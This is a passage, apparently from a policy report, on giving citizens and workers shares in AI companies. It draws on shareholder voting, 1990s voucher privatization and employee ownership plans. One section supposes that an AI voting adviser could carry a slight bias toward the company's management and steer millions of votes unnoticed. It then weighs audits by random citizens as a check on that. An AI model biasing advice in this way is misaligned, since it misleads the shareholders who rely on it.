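Later researchers have objected that most American companies have at least one shareholder with 5 percent or more. But 5 percent is far from a majority, and giving every citizen an equal holding would create the dispersed ownership that Berle and Means described.

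### What one vote is worth

Suppose a woman owns $1,000 of stock in an AI company worth $1 trillion, and shareholders are about to vote on a change that would raise the company's value by 1 percent, or $10 billion. Her stock would gain $10. If she needs an hour to study the question and values her time at $30 an hour, she would lose $20 by studying it, even if her vote were certain to decide the result.

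A shareholder with ten votes will almost certainly not change the result. Suppose shareholders cast 7 billion votes, and every result from a 60–40 win to a 60–40 defeat is equally likely. The margin could then be anywhere from 1.4 billion votes in favor to 1.4 billion against, a range of 2.8 billion. Her ten votes have a 1 in 280 million chance of turning a defeat into a victory, so her expected gain from voting is about four millionths of a cent.

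She may also care about other people. If the change would save displaced workers $10 billion, and she valued their money as highly as her own, a 1 in 280 million chance of saving it would be worth about $36 to her, slightly more than her hour is worth. If she valued each of their dollars at one cent, the chance would be worth 36 cents. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a little concern for others was enough to determine how a shareholder voted, but she would need much more concern to spend an hour finding out how to vote.

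An investor with 5 percent of the company would gain $500 million from the same change and could afford a team of analysts. Fifty million people with $1,000 each would together own as much, but someone would have to find them, persuade them and pay for the campaign. Each would get the same $10 whether or not they helped.

### How managers set the agenda

In most elections of directors, the board nominates one candidate for each seat, and the company pays to send out the ballots. An American shareholder who wants different directors has to recruit candidates and, under rules in force since 2022, solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. The challenger pays for this, while the sitting directors campaign with the company's money.

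The board also chooses when to hold a vote and can call one off. *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (Wilson, 2026) describes how the online retailer MercadoLibre proposed moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2025, then withdrew the plan after two firms that advise large investors on voting criticised it. Those investors therefore had some influence, but the board avoided a defeat and can propose the move again.

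Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, a company must include qualifying proposals from shareholders, including small ones, on its ballot, but most proposals are only advisory. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. Average support for those that reached a vote rose to 27.9 percent, well short of a majority.

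Shareholders may lose even this route. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urged Congress in December to oppose the SEC's rescission of the rule. Companies can also fight individual proposals. ExxonMobil sued two investors over a climate proposal in 2024 and kept the case going after they withdrew it. A court dismissed the remaining claim only after one of the investors, Arjuna Capital, promised never to submit another climate proposal to the company. ExxonMobil's 2025 ballot had no shareholder proposals.

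### Who votes

Individual investors don't vote most of their shares. They voted 28.0 percent of them in the 2025 season, down from 30.1 percent in 2021, according to *ProxyPulse*, a yearly report from Broadridge, which handles much of America's shareholder voting. Institutions such as pension funds and fund managers voted 76.6 percent, down from 83.0 percent. Individuals owned 29 percent of the shares, so they cast about 13 percent of the votes.

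Broadridge's data for 2026 show that individuals owned 6 billion more shares than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. The additional shares voted equal a third of the additional shares owned, so individuals' turnout would have risen only slightly.

Stake size partly explains the voting gap between individuals and institutions. Many professional managers also have a legal duty to handle their clients' votes responsibly and employ people to do it.

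### Index funds and their incentives

Index funds, which track an index such as the S&P 500, have concentrated many of the votes that were scattered among small shareholders. The firms that manage these funds normally vote the shares, and three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate the business. If they wanted to, these three could put more pressure on a chief executive than millions of separate savers could.

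*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) argues that these firms have strong incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to the companies' managers. Suppose an index fund owns 5 percent of the trillion-dollar company and charges savers 0.05 percent of their money each year. If the fund's vote raised the company's value by 1 percent, savers would gain $500 million, but the firm's fees would rise by only $250,000 a year. The effort wouldn't attract customers either, because a rival fund that tracked the same index would gain just as much without doing any work.

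Fund firms benefit from deferring to corporate managers. They want to run the retirement plans of the companies whose shares they vote, and a reputation for removing chief executives wouldn't help them win that business. They may also fear regulation if they appear to be running much of the economy. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that index funds own more than a fifth of American public companies and that their share is growing. Weak oversight by a few firms therefore affects nearly every large company.

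The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock have replied that the largest index managers still gain more from an informed vote than almost any other shareholder, because they own so much. Both sides can be right, since $250,000 is small compared with a $500 million benefit to savers but would still pay for more study than the woman with ten shares will ever do.

### A small fund that won seats at ExxonMobil

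In 2021 a hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning 0.02 percent of the shares. It argued that the oil company had performed badly and had no serious plan for a shift away from fossil fuels. Wilson attributes the win to support from BlackRock, State Street and major pension funds.

Engine No. 1 could not have won without those institutions. It had to persuade dozens of professional investors rather than millions of individuals, and years of poor returns gave even investors with little interest in the climate a reason to listen. Engine No. 1 also nominated experienced candidates from the energy industry. No founder held enough votes to block them, whereas Zuckerberg could block such candidates at Meta.

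Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil would have been hard to justify by the fund's holding alone. The fund reportedly spent about $12.5 million, while ExxonMobil spent $35 million. Its ExxonMobil shares were worth roughly $50 million, so a 10 percent rise in their price would have earned it $5 million. The fund was also launching an investment business, which probably benefited a great deal from the publicity. A citizens' group would need some other source of money for such a campaign.

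Three directors could not outvote the other nine. In 2023 ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer, a large oil producer, for about $60 billion.

Shareholders with much larger stakes have led other successful revolts. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes shareholders defeating management-backed deals at companies where a holder of 6.2 percent or 27.5 percent led the opposition.

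### Passing votes back to savers

Under pass-through voting, a fund votes its shares as its investors instruct. More than 900 American funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, according to Randall.

Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors took part in its programme in 2026, six times as many as in 2025. They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion that was eligible, or just under 4 percent. About one in 43 of the roughly 22 million eligible people joined. In Vanguard's own research, 57 percent of investors had said they wanted to join such programmes. Enrolment has become easier since then, and Vanguard plans to include all its US stock index funds in 2027, so the numbers should keep rising. If Vanguard's eligible funds owned 5 percent of a company, this year's participants would have directed about 0.2 percent of its votes.

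Participants mostly don't decide individual questions. They pick a standing policy from a short menu:

| Policy | Share of participating money, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 38% |
| Vote as the fund's own managers do | 28% |
| An adviser's policy focused on investors' wealth | 22% |
| An adviser's policy focused on environmental and social issues | 12% |
| Copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote | 1% |

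This makes taking part easy, because an investor chooses once instead of reading every ballot. But a worker who wanted an AI company to slow its job cuts would have no option written for that purpose. Investors holding two-thirds of the money gave their votes to the company's board or back to the fund's managers.

Pass-through voting can even help a company's managers by breaking up the blocks of votes that could defeat them. Engine No. 1 might have lost if BlackRock's and State Street's savers had cast those votes themselves and mostly followed the board.

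### Voting with the board by default

In September 2025, ExxonMobil began letting its individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. Shareholders who enrol can exclude contested board elections and major transactions, override the instruction for a particular meeting, or cancel it at any time. The company reminds them every year that they are enrolled, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the scheme.

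ExxonMobil reasonably argues that voting takes too long. Its *Your shares, your say* (2025) calculates that spending five minutes on each of the 28,000 items that roughly 3,000 American companies put to a vote in 2024 would take an investor a year of full-time work. Individuals own nearly 40 percent of ExxonMobil and have usually left three-quarters of those shares unvoted. The company also points out that As You Sow, an activist group, already votes shares automatically for people who support its aims.

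ExxonMobil's automatic voting system doesn't let shareholders give a standing instruction to vote against the board. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Sued by Pension Over New Automatic Voting System* (2025) reports that a Florida pension fund sued over this. New York City's comptroller proposed that the company add several independent options, but shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2026, with 23.5 percent in favour.

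At the same meeting, 71.3 percent voted to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where shareholders may find it harder to sue directors. The Texas Stock Exchange's *TXSE Welcomes Exxon Shareholder Vote to Redomicile to Texas* (2026) called the vote a win for individual investors and praised ExxonMobil's approach. The scheme probably didn't decide the result. By March, the more than 100,000 people enrolled in it held just over 3 percent of the shares. Without their votes, support would still have been about 70 percent, and the move needed only a simple majority.

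The scheme could matter much more if it grew. Individuals have usually left about 30 percent of the company's shares unvoted. If the owners of all those shares enrolled, turnout would be very high, but the board would be almost impossible to remove, because a challenger would need more than 71 percent of the remaining shares to win, even if every one of them voted.

### AI systems that vote

An AI adviser could read all 28,000 ballot items, ask each citizen a few questions about their priorities, and vote accordingly. The woman with ten shares would no longer have to weigh $30 of her time against four millionths of a cent. Her adviser could also coordinate with other people's advisers, so that fifty million small holders could act like one investor with a 5 percent stake. Large investors are already moving toward using AI in voting. JPMorgan's fund-management arm said in early 2026 that it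 would replace outside voting advisers with its own AI system.

Most citizens would probably never change the adviser's default settings, judging by how few of Vanguard's savers have chosen a voting policy. Suppose that 100 million people own 30 percent of an AI company through a public scheme, and nine in ten accept the default. The adviser's supplier, which writes that default, would then direct 27 percent of the company's votes without owning any shares. That is more than the largest shareholder controls in most big companies.

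The supplier might also be the company holding the election. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's model advised citizens on who should run the company, the directors would be overseeing the product that helped to elect them. An independent supplier that rented its model from one of these companies would have a similar conflict. Even a slight bias towards management would shift millions of votes in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of people who decide separately partly cancel out. Few users would notice the bias, because checking the advice would take as long as studying the ballot.

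Users don't each have to check the adviser themselves, though. The scheme could pay 500 randomly chosen citizens $30 an hour to study an important vote for a day, at a cost of $120,000, and compare their decisions with the adviser's. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the citizens' stake would be worth $300 billion, so the scheme could afford to do this often. It could also publish the adviser's planned votes before each meeting and let citizens switch to a competing supplier.

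These measures would give citizens real control over the adviser only if someone answerable to them could act on the results by rewriting the default or dismissing the supplier. That person or body would also have to find board candidates, because otherwise the AI system would cast millions of well-informed votes for the company's own nominees.

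## Giving shares to every citizen

An AI adviser can only vote shares that citizens still own. The best evidence on whether citizens would keep a stake in AI companies is what happened to the shares that several governments gave their people in the 1990s, which covered a large part of each country's industry. These governments used voucher privatization, in which citizens received certificates for free or nearly free and could exchange them for shares in state companies. Hamm, King and Stuckler (2012), in *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries*, estimate that about half of the formerly communist countries used this method to some degree.

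### Russia's 150 million vouchers

Russia ran the largest programme. Between October 1992 and January 1993, every citizen, children included, could collect one voucher from a savings bank for 25 rubles, or about 5 cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, report that people picked up almost 97 percent of some 150 million vouchers. Owners could bid a voucher for shares at an auction, swap it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it for cash. Many people did not know which to choose, including a 24-year-old quoted in the Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start*, who planned to let his parents decide.

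Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles, and Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, had said that one would eventually be worth two Volga cars. The market price varied widely. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* gives a street price of 9,200 rubles at the start of October 1992 and 3,950 the following March, when parliament and President Boris Yeltsin were fighting over reform. The price recovered after Yeltsin won a referendum in April, and by early November 1993 it had reached 27,000 rubles, but inflation had weakened the ruble so much that this was only a little over $20.

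Most shares never reached the public auctions. Workers and managers at each company first chose one of three packages for themselves:

| What workers and managers received | Companies choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|
| Workers got 25% of the shares free but without votes, managers could buy 5% cheaply, and both could later buy another 10% at a discount | 21.0% |
| Workers and managers could buy 51% of the shares, all with votes, at a price based on mid-1992 book values, and another 5% later | 77.8% |
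| Managers could buy up to 40% cheaply if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1.3% |

High inflation made a price based on 1992 book values very low. Most workforces took the 51 percent because they feared outsiders would otherwise gain control. The average auction then offered the public only about a fifth of a company. A car worker could get shares in the car factory as well as a voucher, while a teacher or a pensioner got only the voucher.

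By June 1993 the voucher auctions had sold about 3 percent of Russian industry for 15 million vouchers worth less than $10 each, or at most $150 million. At that price, all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion, or $33 per citizen. Buyers valued Russian manufacturers at about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 for American ones. Old machinery explains some of the gap, but Boycko and colleagues think bidders mainly expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 percent of the value before outside shareholders received anything.

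### How managers kept control

Two small surveys, covering 55 companies in total, found that managers and workers together ended up with 61 and 70 percent of the shares on average. Outsiders held 19 and 14 percent, and the state held most of the rest. Managers alone owned 17 percent in the survey that counted them separately, but they could usually rely on the workers' votes too.

Managers challenged by outside investors threatened to dismiss workers who supported the challenge. Some rigged the vote count, physically threatened their opponents at shareholder meetings, or refused to enter share purchases in the company's register, so that the buyer had no proof of ownership. Others illegally changed the charter to give each shareholder one vote regardless of how many shares they held, which favored managers because their employees far outnumbered the outside investors.

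Outsiders had the best chance when one of them could buy a large block of shares. Vouchers traded on dozens of exchanges, so a wealthy buyer could collect thousands and bid them together. At ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees, 30 percent of the shares were on offer, and seven large investors with business ties bought 28 percent. By mid-1993, about 550 investment funds had also collected 25 million vouchers, a sixth of the total, but most took no interest in how companies were run.

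When the voucher stage of Russia's privatization ended in mid-1994, more than 40 million Russians held shares in companies or funds, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Russia then had more shareholders than the United States, but very few Russian shareholders had any influence over a company.

### Loans for shares

Russia's best-known oligarchs got their largest companies through a different scheme. In late 1995 the government was short of money and faced an election the next summer. It borrowed from a few banks and pledged its shares in about a dozen large companies as security. The banks ran the auctions that decided who would lend, and often won them. When the government didn't repay, the banks sold the shares, mostly to their own affiliates.

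A loan of $159 million secured 45 percent of the oil company Yukos. The bank running the auction for a controlling stake in Norilsk Nickel, the world's largest nickel producer, disqualified a rival that had offered $355 million and secured the stake with a loan of $170.1 million. Political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that the scheme covered only a small part of the economy and that several of the companies later became more productive. But ordinary citizens had no part in these sales and could not use their vouchers in them.

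### Czech points and investment funds

Czechoslovakia tried to give its citizens a larger role. In 1992 any adult could pay about $35, roughly a week's wages, for a booklet of 1,000 investment points, and more than 8 million people did. They could bid their points for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. The Czech Republic held a second wave after the country split in 1993.

The bidding took place in rounds. Suppose a brewery offered 100,000 shares at 50 points each:

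- If people ordered 60,000 shares, everyone got what they had ordered, and the other 40,000 went into the next round at a lower price.
- If they ordered 110,000, individuals got their full orders and investment funds got less than they had asked for.
- If they ordered 300,000, nobody got any. Bidders kept their points, and the price rose for the next round.

This was a sensible way to find prices for companies that had never had any, but few people could judge 1,500 companies. Private investment funds offered to choose for them. The most aggressive salesman was Viktor Kožený, whose Harvard funds had no connection with Harvard University. He promised to pay people ten times the cost of the booklet after a year and a day. Other funds made similar offers. In total, investment funds collected about 72 percent of the points in the first wave and 64 percent in the second.

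This solved a problem Russia had faced, because a fund with a fifth of a company's shares could stand up to the company's managers. But the people who had handed over their points could not easily stand up to the fund. Fund managers typically earned a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the fund's assets. Suppose a fund owned 20 percent of the brewery, and the fund's manager had the brewery sell beer too cheaply to a trading company he owned. If this moved 10 million crowns out of the brewery, the fund's stake would lose 2 million crowns and the manager's fee would fall by 40,000 crowns a year, while his trading company would gain the whole 10 million.

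Czechs called this practice tunnelling, as if someone had carried out the company's assets through a tunnel. A manager could also sell the company's land to a friend, or have the company guarantee a loan he never meant to repay. Tunnelling was hard to prosecute because each contract could look like ordinary business. Large banks, in which the state still held big stakes, ran many of the leading funds and also lent to the companies those funds owned, so they had little reason to expose a bad borrower. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Czech court convicted him in his absence of defrauding his funds' investors.

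### Poland's ready-made funds

Polish reformers wanted every company to have a strong owner and every fund to be supervised, so the state created the funds itself. It put 512 companies, a modest part of Polish industry, under fifteen National Investment Funds. In each company, one lead fund got 33 percent of the shares, which made it the largest shareholder from the first day. The other fourteen funds divided 27 percent, or just under 2 percent each. Employees got 15 percent free, and the state kept 25 percent.

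From late 1995, about 26 million adults each paid 20 złoty (about $8) for a certificate they could exchange for one share in every fund. Everyone held the same spread of investments, and nobody had to choose between companies or rely on a salesman's advice. The state appointed the funds' first boards, which hired banks and consulting firms to manage the companies.

The design prevented insiders from taking over most companies, and Poland avoided looting on the Czech scale. But the design did much less to give citizens control. The managers received large fixed fees even when their companies did badly, and they fought with the boards over who was in charge. Most people soon sold their certificates, often for several times the fee they had paid, and banks and other investors bought them and took control of the funds. The funds' shares later lost much of their value.

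Russia's reformers had considered and rejected funds of this kind. Boycko and colleagues explain that the funds would have been hard to set up across Russia, would have given people no choice of investment, and would have united company managers against the programme. The reformers' greatest fear was that politicians would end up running the funds.

### The case for speed

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the Russian government, argued that state companies were inefficient because politicians subsidized them to keep unneeded workers or build in the wrong places. A private owner would lose profits by agreeing to this, so politicians would have to pay more. They also argued that giving shares away quickly would create millions of supporters of privatization before the next political crisis, while any delay would give opponents time to stop it.

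They found some evidence for this in the 1993 referendum. Among 60 regions that had held auctions, those that had privatized more gave Yeltsin more support, even after allowing for differences in income and city population. But as they acknowledge, reform-minded regions might have both privatized faster and voted for Yeltsin.

The reformers also had to make concessions to move quickly. Workers and managers had strong allies in parliament, so the reformers offered them cheap shares to get the programme through. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Voucher Privatization*, conclude that politics largely determined both the decision to adopt such programmes and their design. A government that wanted to hand out AI shares quickly would face similar pressure to win the support of founders and large investors, and the easiest way would be to leave them in control.

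The advisers wanted to free companies from politicians' control rather than give citizens leverage, and a manager with a large stake was a reasonable owner for that purpose.

### What went wrong

Supporters of fast privatization expected the new owners to demand honest courts to protect their property. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), who had once hoped for this themselves, explain in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* why it didn't happen. A court that punishes theft helps a small outside shareholder but hurts a manager who is stealing from the company, and the manager has more money to spend on politics. They write that the men who bought Russia's largest companies cheaply used the proceeds to corrupt officials and block reforms. They estimate that the group that controlled Yukos skimmed more than 30 cents of every dollar the company took in.

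Besides theft, they blame punitive taxes, organised crime and corrupt officials, which would have discouraged even an honest owner from investing. They conclude that a country should build the institutions that control self-dealing before rapidly privatising large companies.

Privatization's effect on companies' performance varied by region and owner. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues (2009) reviewed two decades of studies, giving more weight to those with better methods. Method matters because governments often privatized their best companies first, which makes private ownership look more effective than it was. In Central Europe, privatization mostly improved performance, especially under foreign owners. In Russia and most of the other former Soviet republics, selling to domestic owners had either no clear effect or a harmful one. David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy (2006) followed manufacturing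 companies over many years and found that domestic privatization raised productivity by about 15 percent in Romania, 8 percent in Hungary and 2 percent in Ukraine, and lowered it by about 3 percent in Russia.

These results are about efficiency. A company can become more productive without its citizen shareholders receiving any of the gain, and the studies don't measure whether those shareholders could influence the company.

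### Did vouchers weaken the state?

Hamm and colleagues make the most serious charge against mass privatization when they argue that it damaged governments as well as companies. Profits from state companies had funded much of the budget. After privatization, the government needed to tax the companies instead, but owners who were stripping assets or trading by barter paid little. Officials went unpaid and took bribes, which made it still harder to collect taxes or enforce the law.

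A study compared about 25 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2000, counting a country as a mass privatizer if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large companies. After allowing for things like war, oil and other reforms, government spending was about 20 percent lower in the mass-privatizing countries than in the others, and output per person was more than 16 percent lower. The study also used a survey of several thousand company managers. In the mass-privatizing countries, privatized companies with domestic owners were 78 percent more likely than state companies to use barter, 56 percent more likely to owe back taxes and 41 percent less likely to have invested.

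Hamm and colleagues tested several measures of a country's starting condition and found no sign that weak governments chose vouchers because they couldn't organise anything else. But when they adjusted for the factors that made countries choose mass privatization, the estimated loss of output rose from 16 percent to nearly 43 percent. That is more than Russia's whole decline between 1990 and 1996, so the adjustment may be unreliable. Part of the original 16 percent also reflects lower government spending, which counts towards output.

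John Bennett, Saul Estrin and Giovanni Urga reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, finding that countries that privatized with vouchers grew faster than those that used other methods. Earle and Scott Gehlbach criticised an earlier study by King and Stuckler that linked mass privatization to higher death rates. They found that the link disappeared when they recalculated the measure of mass privatization, allowed a short delay for it to take effect, or took account of each country's existing trend. Their criticism is a reason to be careful with results from so few countries, though it doesn't refute the later work on state spending.

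The effect on spending was also concentrated in the former Soviet Union. Elsewhere, Hamm and colleagues found no significant effect after including their controls. Vouchers seem to have been most dangerous where the state was already collapsing.

### Separating the vouchers from the collapse

Russia's output fell by about 15 percent in 1992, but the first voucher auctions weren't held until that December, and they sold only eighteen companies. Vouchers therefore can't have started the collapse, though they may have prolonged it.

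The Czech Republic is a better test of the vouchers themselves. It was the second-richest country in the region, with little foreign debt and an older tradition of property law, yet tunnelling was widespread. Hamm and colleagues note that by 1999 it had the worst scores in Central and Eastern Europe for protecting property rights. Its government took back many of the voucher companies and then sold them to foreign investors.

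Supervision explains much of this. In 2001, Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer compared the Czech and Polish stock markets. The two countries had similar incomes and legal traditions, but Poland created an independent securities regulator in 1991 and gave it real powers, while the Czechs left the job to a small office in the finance ministry until 1998. Polish companies raised new money from investors, whereas the Prague exchange delisted more than a thousand companies, whose small shareholders had trouble finding a buyer at a fair price.

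Russian courts had a harder task than Polish ones, whatever their relative quality, because control of an oil field was worth enough to bribe a judge for, which was less often true of a Polish furniture factory. In *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, Fox and Heller trace the failures to how the programme first divided up the shares. The insider packages that gave managers and workers their majority would have had the same effect whether the public paid for the remaining shares with vouchers or cash.

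Even with better courts, vouchers would have had two weaknesses. They split the public's stake into pieces too small for anyone to defend, so funds or insiders ended up with the votes. People could also sell them immediately, as Russians did when prices were rising many times faster than their savings. Selling was a reasonable choice for a pensioner who needed food.

Americans would be under less pressure, but they too would be tempted to sell small holdings of AI shares. For instance, the roughly $200 per American in Anthropic's public benefit fund comes to about two and a half shares. Someone behind on the rent would have a good reason to sell them and almost no reason to keep them for the votes.

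### Roemer's coupons

The economist John Roemer designed a system to prevent this in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every citizen would receive an equal number of coupons at adulthood and could use them to buy shares. Nobody could sell coupons or shares for money, give them away or leave them to their children. When a citizen died, their shares would return to the state treasury, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

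A hypothetical country has one million adults and companies worth $100 billion, or $100,000 per adult. Each adult gets 1,000 coupons, so one coupon stands for $100 of capital. Larch, the robotics company worth $5 million, has 1,000 shares, which cost 50 coupons each. A 21-year-old woman spends all her coupons on 20 Larch shares. At last year's dividend of $100 a share, she receives $2,000 a year in ordinary money.

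If Larch does well and its shares rise to 60 coupons, she can exchange hers for 1,200 coupons and buy into another company. Share prices therefore still show which companies people think are well run. But if a rich neighbour offers her $60,000 in cash for the shares, she can't accept. He can invest only his own 1,000 coupons, however much money he has. To get a majority of a company worth $5 billion, he would need the coupons of 25,000 people.

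Roemer thought giving shares to every citizen would change politics as well as incomes. Suppose companies in a country of one million adults could earn an extra $1 billion a year by polluting, doing $2,000 of harm to each adult. If everyone owned an equal part of the companies, each person would gain $1,000 and lose $2,000, so they would all want the government to forbid the pollution. If one percent of adults owned everything, each of those 10,000 people would gain $100,000 and lose $2,000. They would have a strong reason to lobby for the right to pollute, and the money to do it. The same reasoning applies to other profitable harms, such as cutting jobs faster than workers can find new ones.

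### What a ban on selling costs

The woman with $100,000 of Larch shares can't use them to pay for an operation or start a business. A lender might offer her $10,000 today in return for ten years of dividends, worth $20,000, and a promise to vote as he says. This would get around the ban on selling, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such deals, though some people would make them anyway.

Companies could also sell their assets and pay the proceeds to their shareholders. If Larch sold its machines and paid out the $5 million as a dividend, its shares would become worthless, but shareholders would keep $5,000 per share. An 80-year-old whose shares will soon go back to the treasury would find this attractive. The state would need to limit how much companies could pay out and check that they complied.

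Raising money would be harder still. In Roemer's system, companies can't sell shares for cash. They borrow from banks, or issue shares for coupons, which they exchange for money at the treasury. The treasury's exchange rate therefore affects how much the whole country invests. Under these rules, Anthropic, which expects about $117 billion from its recent share sales, would have had to get that money from lenders or the government.

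A ban on selling would also keep ownership dispersed, so no investor could build a stake large enough to replace bad managers. Roemer wanted banks to monitor companies instead, as large Japanese banks once did. That would shift much of the public's influence to bankers.

A government could avoid some of these drawbacks by applying the ban only to the citizens' shares. An AI company could keep selling ordinary shares to investors while its charter created a separate class that citizens could not sell or pledge. The citizens' class would need a fixed number of board seats or a veto, because otherwise each sale of new shares would reduce its voting power.

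In the 1990s, Kazakhstan barred citizens from selling their privatization coupons and required them to deposit the coupons in investment funds. This stopped people from selling for the price of a meal, but it gave the fund managers the votes.

A ban also lasts only as long as legislators keep it. Chile's workers have held compulsory pension accounts since the 1980s and normally can't withdraw from them before retirement. During the pandemic, Congress allowed three withdrawals, and workers took out roughly $50 billion. Many people needed the money, and voting against the withdrawals would have been very unpopular. Citizens with AI shares could press for the same freedom in the next recession, and buyers who wanted the shares' voting rights would gladly support them.

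### Who votes the shares in individual accounts

On July 4, 2026, the United States opened investment accounts for children under a tax law passed the year before. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028 whose parents sign up. Families can generally add up to $5,000 a year. Normally, nobody can withdraw the money until the year the child turns 18, after which rules similar to those for retirement accounts apply.

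The money must go into low-cost funds that track the S&P 500 or another index of mostly American companies. In an S&P 500 fund, over $400 of a $1,000 deposit goes into eight large technology companies. If the fund earned 7 percent a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

But neither the child nor the parents vote the shares unless the fund's managers choose to offer pass-through voting. Other countries and states with individual accounts have mostly made similar arrangements:

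| Account | When the owner can take money out | Who normally votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| US children's accounts | From the year they turn 18, with tax and sometimes a penalty | The index fund's managers |
| British Child Trust Funds, for children born from 2002 to early 2011 | At 18 | The managers of the chosen fund |
| Chilean pension accounts | At retirement, apart from the pandemic withdrawals | The pension company the worker chose |
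| Connecticut's "baby bonds", for children born into poor families since July 2023 | Between 18 and 30, for approved uses such as education or a home | The state treasurer, or managers the treasurer hires |

The votes have some force in Chile because pension companies there must attend the shareholder meetings of companies in which they hold significant stakes, and the law restricts their support for board candidates linked to the controlling owner. Workers can move to another pension company if they dislike how theirs votes, though few are likely to switch for that reason. Connecticut voters elect the state treasurer, so they have at least an indirect say.

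Congress could require the managers of the American children's funds to follow instructions from parents, and from the children once they turn 18. This would make little difference at the accounts' present size. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so four years of $1,000 deposits would total about $14 billion, or less than 0.03 percent of the value of the companies in the S&P 500.

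## Giving shares to employees

Employees are better placed than most shareholders to use their votes because they know the company, see each other every day and may already have a union to organise them. Many own shares through an employee share ownership plan, known in the United States as an ESOP. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) reports that 28 million Americans took part in employee ownership plans in 2013 and held about 8 percent of American corporate shares through them.

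### How a trust votes the workers' shares

In an ESOP, a trust holds shares for the workers. Suppose Larch's founder retires and sells his 600 shares to such a trust for $5,000 each. The trust borrows the $3 million, and Larch repays the loan over 20 years. Each year the trust moves 30 shares into the workers' individual accounts. When workers leave or retire, Larch buys back their shares.

After five years, the workers' accounts contain 150 shares, and the trust has yet to allocate the other 450. The trust owns 60 percent of Larch, but a trustee, usually chosen by the company's board, casts most of its votes. At a private company like Larch, American law gives workers a say on only a few matters:

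| Decision | Who decides for the trust |
|---|---|
| Electing directors | The trustee |
| Merging, dissolving or selling nearly all the company's assets | Workers for the shares in their accounts, and usually the trustee for the rest |
| Selling the trust's shares to a buyer | The trustee |

If Larch's board proposed a merger and every worker objected, the trustee could still approve it with the support of 51 of the 400 residents. According to NCEO, an American organisation that promotes employee ownership, some plans prevent this by requiring the trustee to vote the unallocated shares in the same proportions as the workers vote theirs.

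A buyer can also avoid the workers' vote by buying the trust's shares instead of the company's assets, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *Practical Considerations for a Private Equity Buyer Contemplating an Acquisition* (2024).

The trustee must also protect the workers' retirement savings, which may conflict with protecting their jobs. If a buyer offered a very good price for Larch and planned to close the workshop, the trustee would find it hard to justify refusing. Workers at listed companies have more say, because they can direct the votes of the shares in their accounts on every question.

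### Performance and takeover defence

Researchers have mostly studied whether employee ownership makes companies perform better, rather than whether it gives workers control. O'Boyle and colleagues combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Employee ownership therefore accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.02 in American samples and 0.06 elsewhere.

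A correlation of 0.04 doesn't mean a 4 percent gain, so it doesn't support O'Boyle and colleagues' suggestion that a firm with $1 million in profits could earn another $40,000. Successful companies may also be more likely to offer shares. This is less of a concern because the 23 samples that compared firms before and after they adopted a plan gave similar results, although those firms may have changed other things at the same time. In the 37 samples that recorded how much employees owned, a larger stake made no detectable difference.

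Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that the effects of share plans at American companies depended on the size of the plan and of the workforce. Plans with less than 5 percent of the shares benefited both workers and other shareholders if the company had a moderate number of employees. They worked less well at companies with very large workforces, where each worker has little to gain from working harder. If 100 workers share 5 percent of a company and one of them adds $1,000 to its value, she gets 50 cents. With 10,000 workers, she would get half a cent. Workers in a small workforce can also notice which colleagues aren't helping.

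Larger plans had small effects on average, because companies often adopted them to save cash by paying workers partly in shares, or to get workers' help in resisting a takeover.

In 1988, while the investment company Shamrock was considering a bid for the camera company Polaroid, Polaroid put 14 percent of its shares into an employee plan, partly paid for by a 5 percent pay cut. Delaware law made a hostile buyer wait three years to complete a merger unless it acquired at least 85 percent of the shares at once. If the workers refused to sell, Shamrock would need almost all the remaining shares to avoid the wait. A Delaware court allowed the plan, and Shamrock gave up a few months later.

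Workers may want to help managers in this way because a new owner might cut jobs. Russian managers kept outsiders away during privatization with similar support from their employees. But workers who help a manager defeat a takeover can't necessarily make that manager do anything for them afterwards.

### United Airlines

*United Airlines* (Kochan 1999) studies the airline when it was the largest American company with majority employee ownership. In July 1994, its pilots, machinists and non-union staff received 55 percent of the company and six years of job security. In return, the pilots and machinists accepted pay cuts of roughly 12 to 15 percent, and non-union staff accepted 8.25 percent. The flight attendants didn't join the deal.

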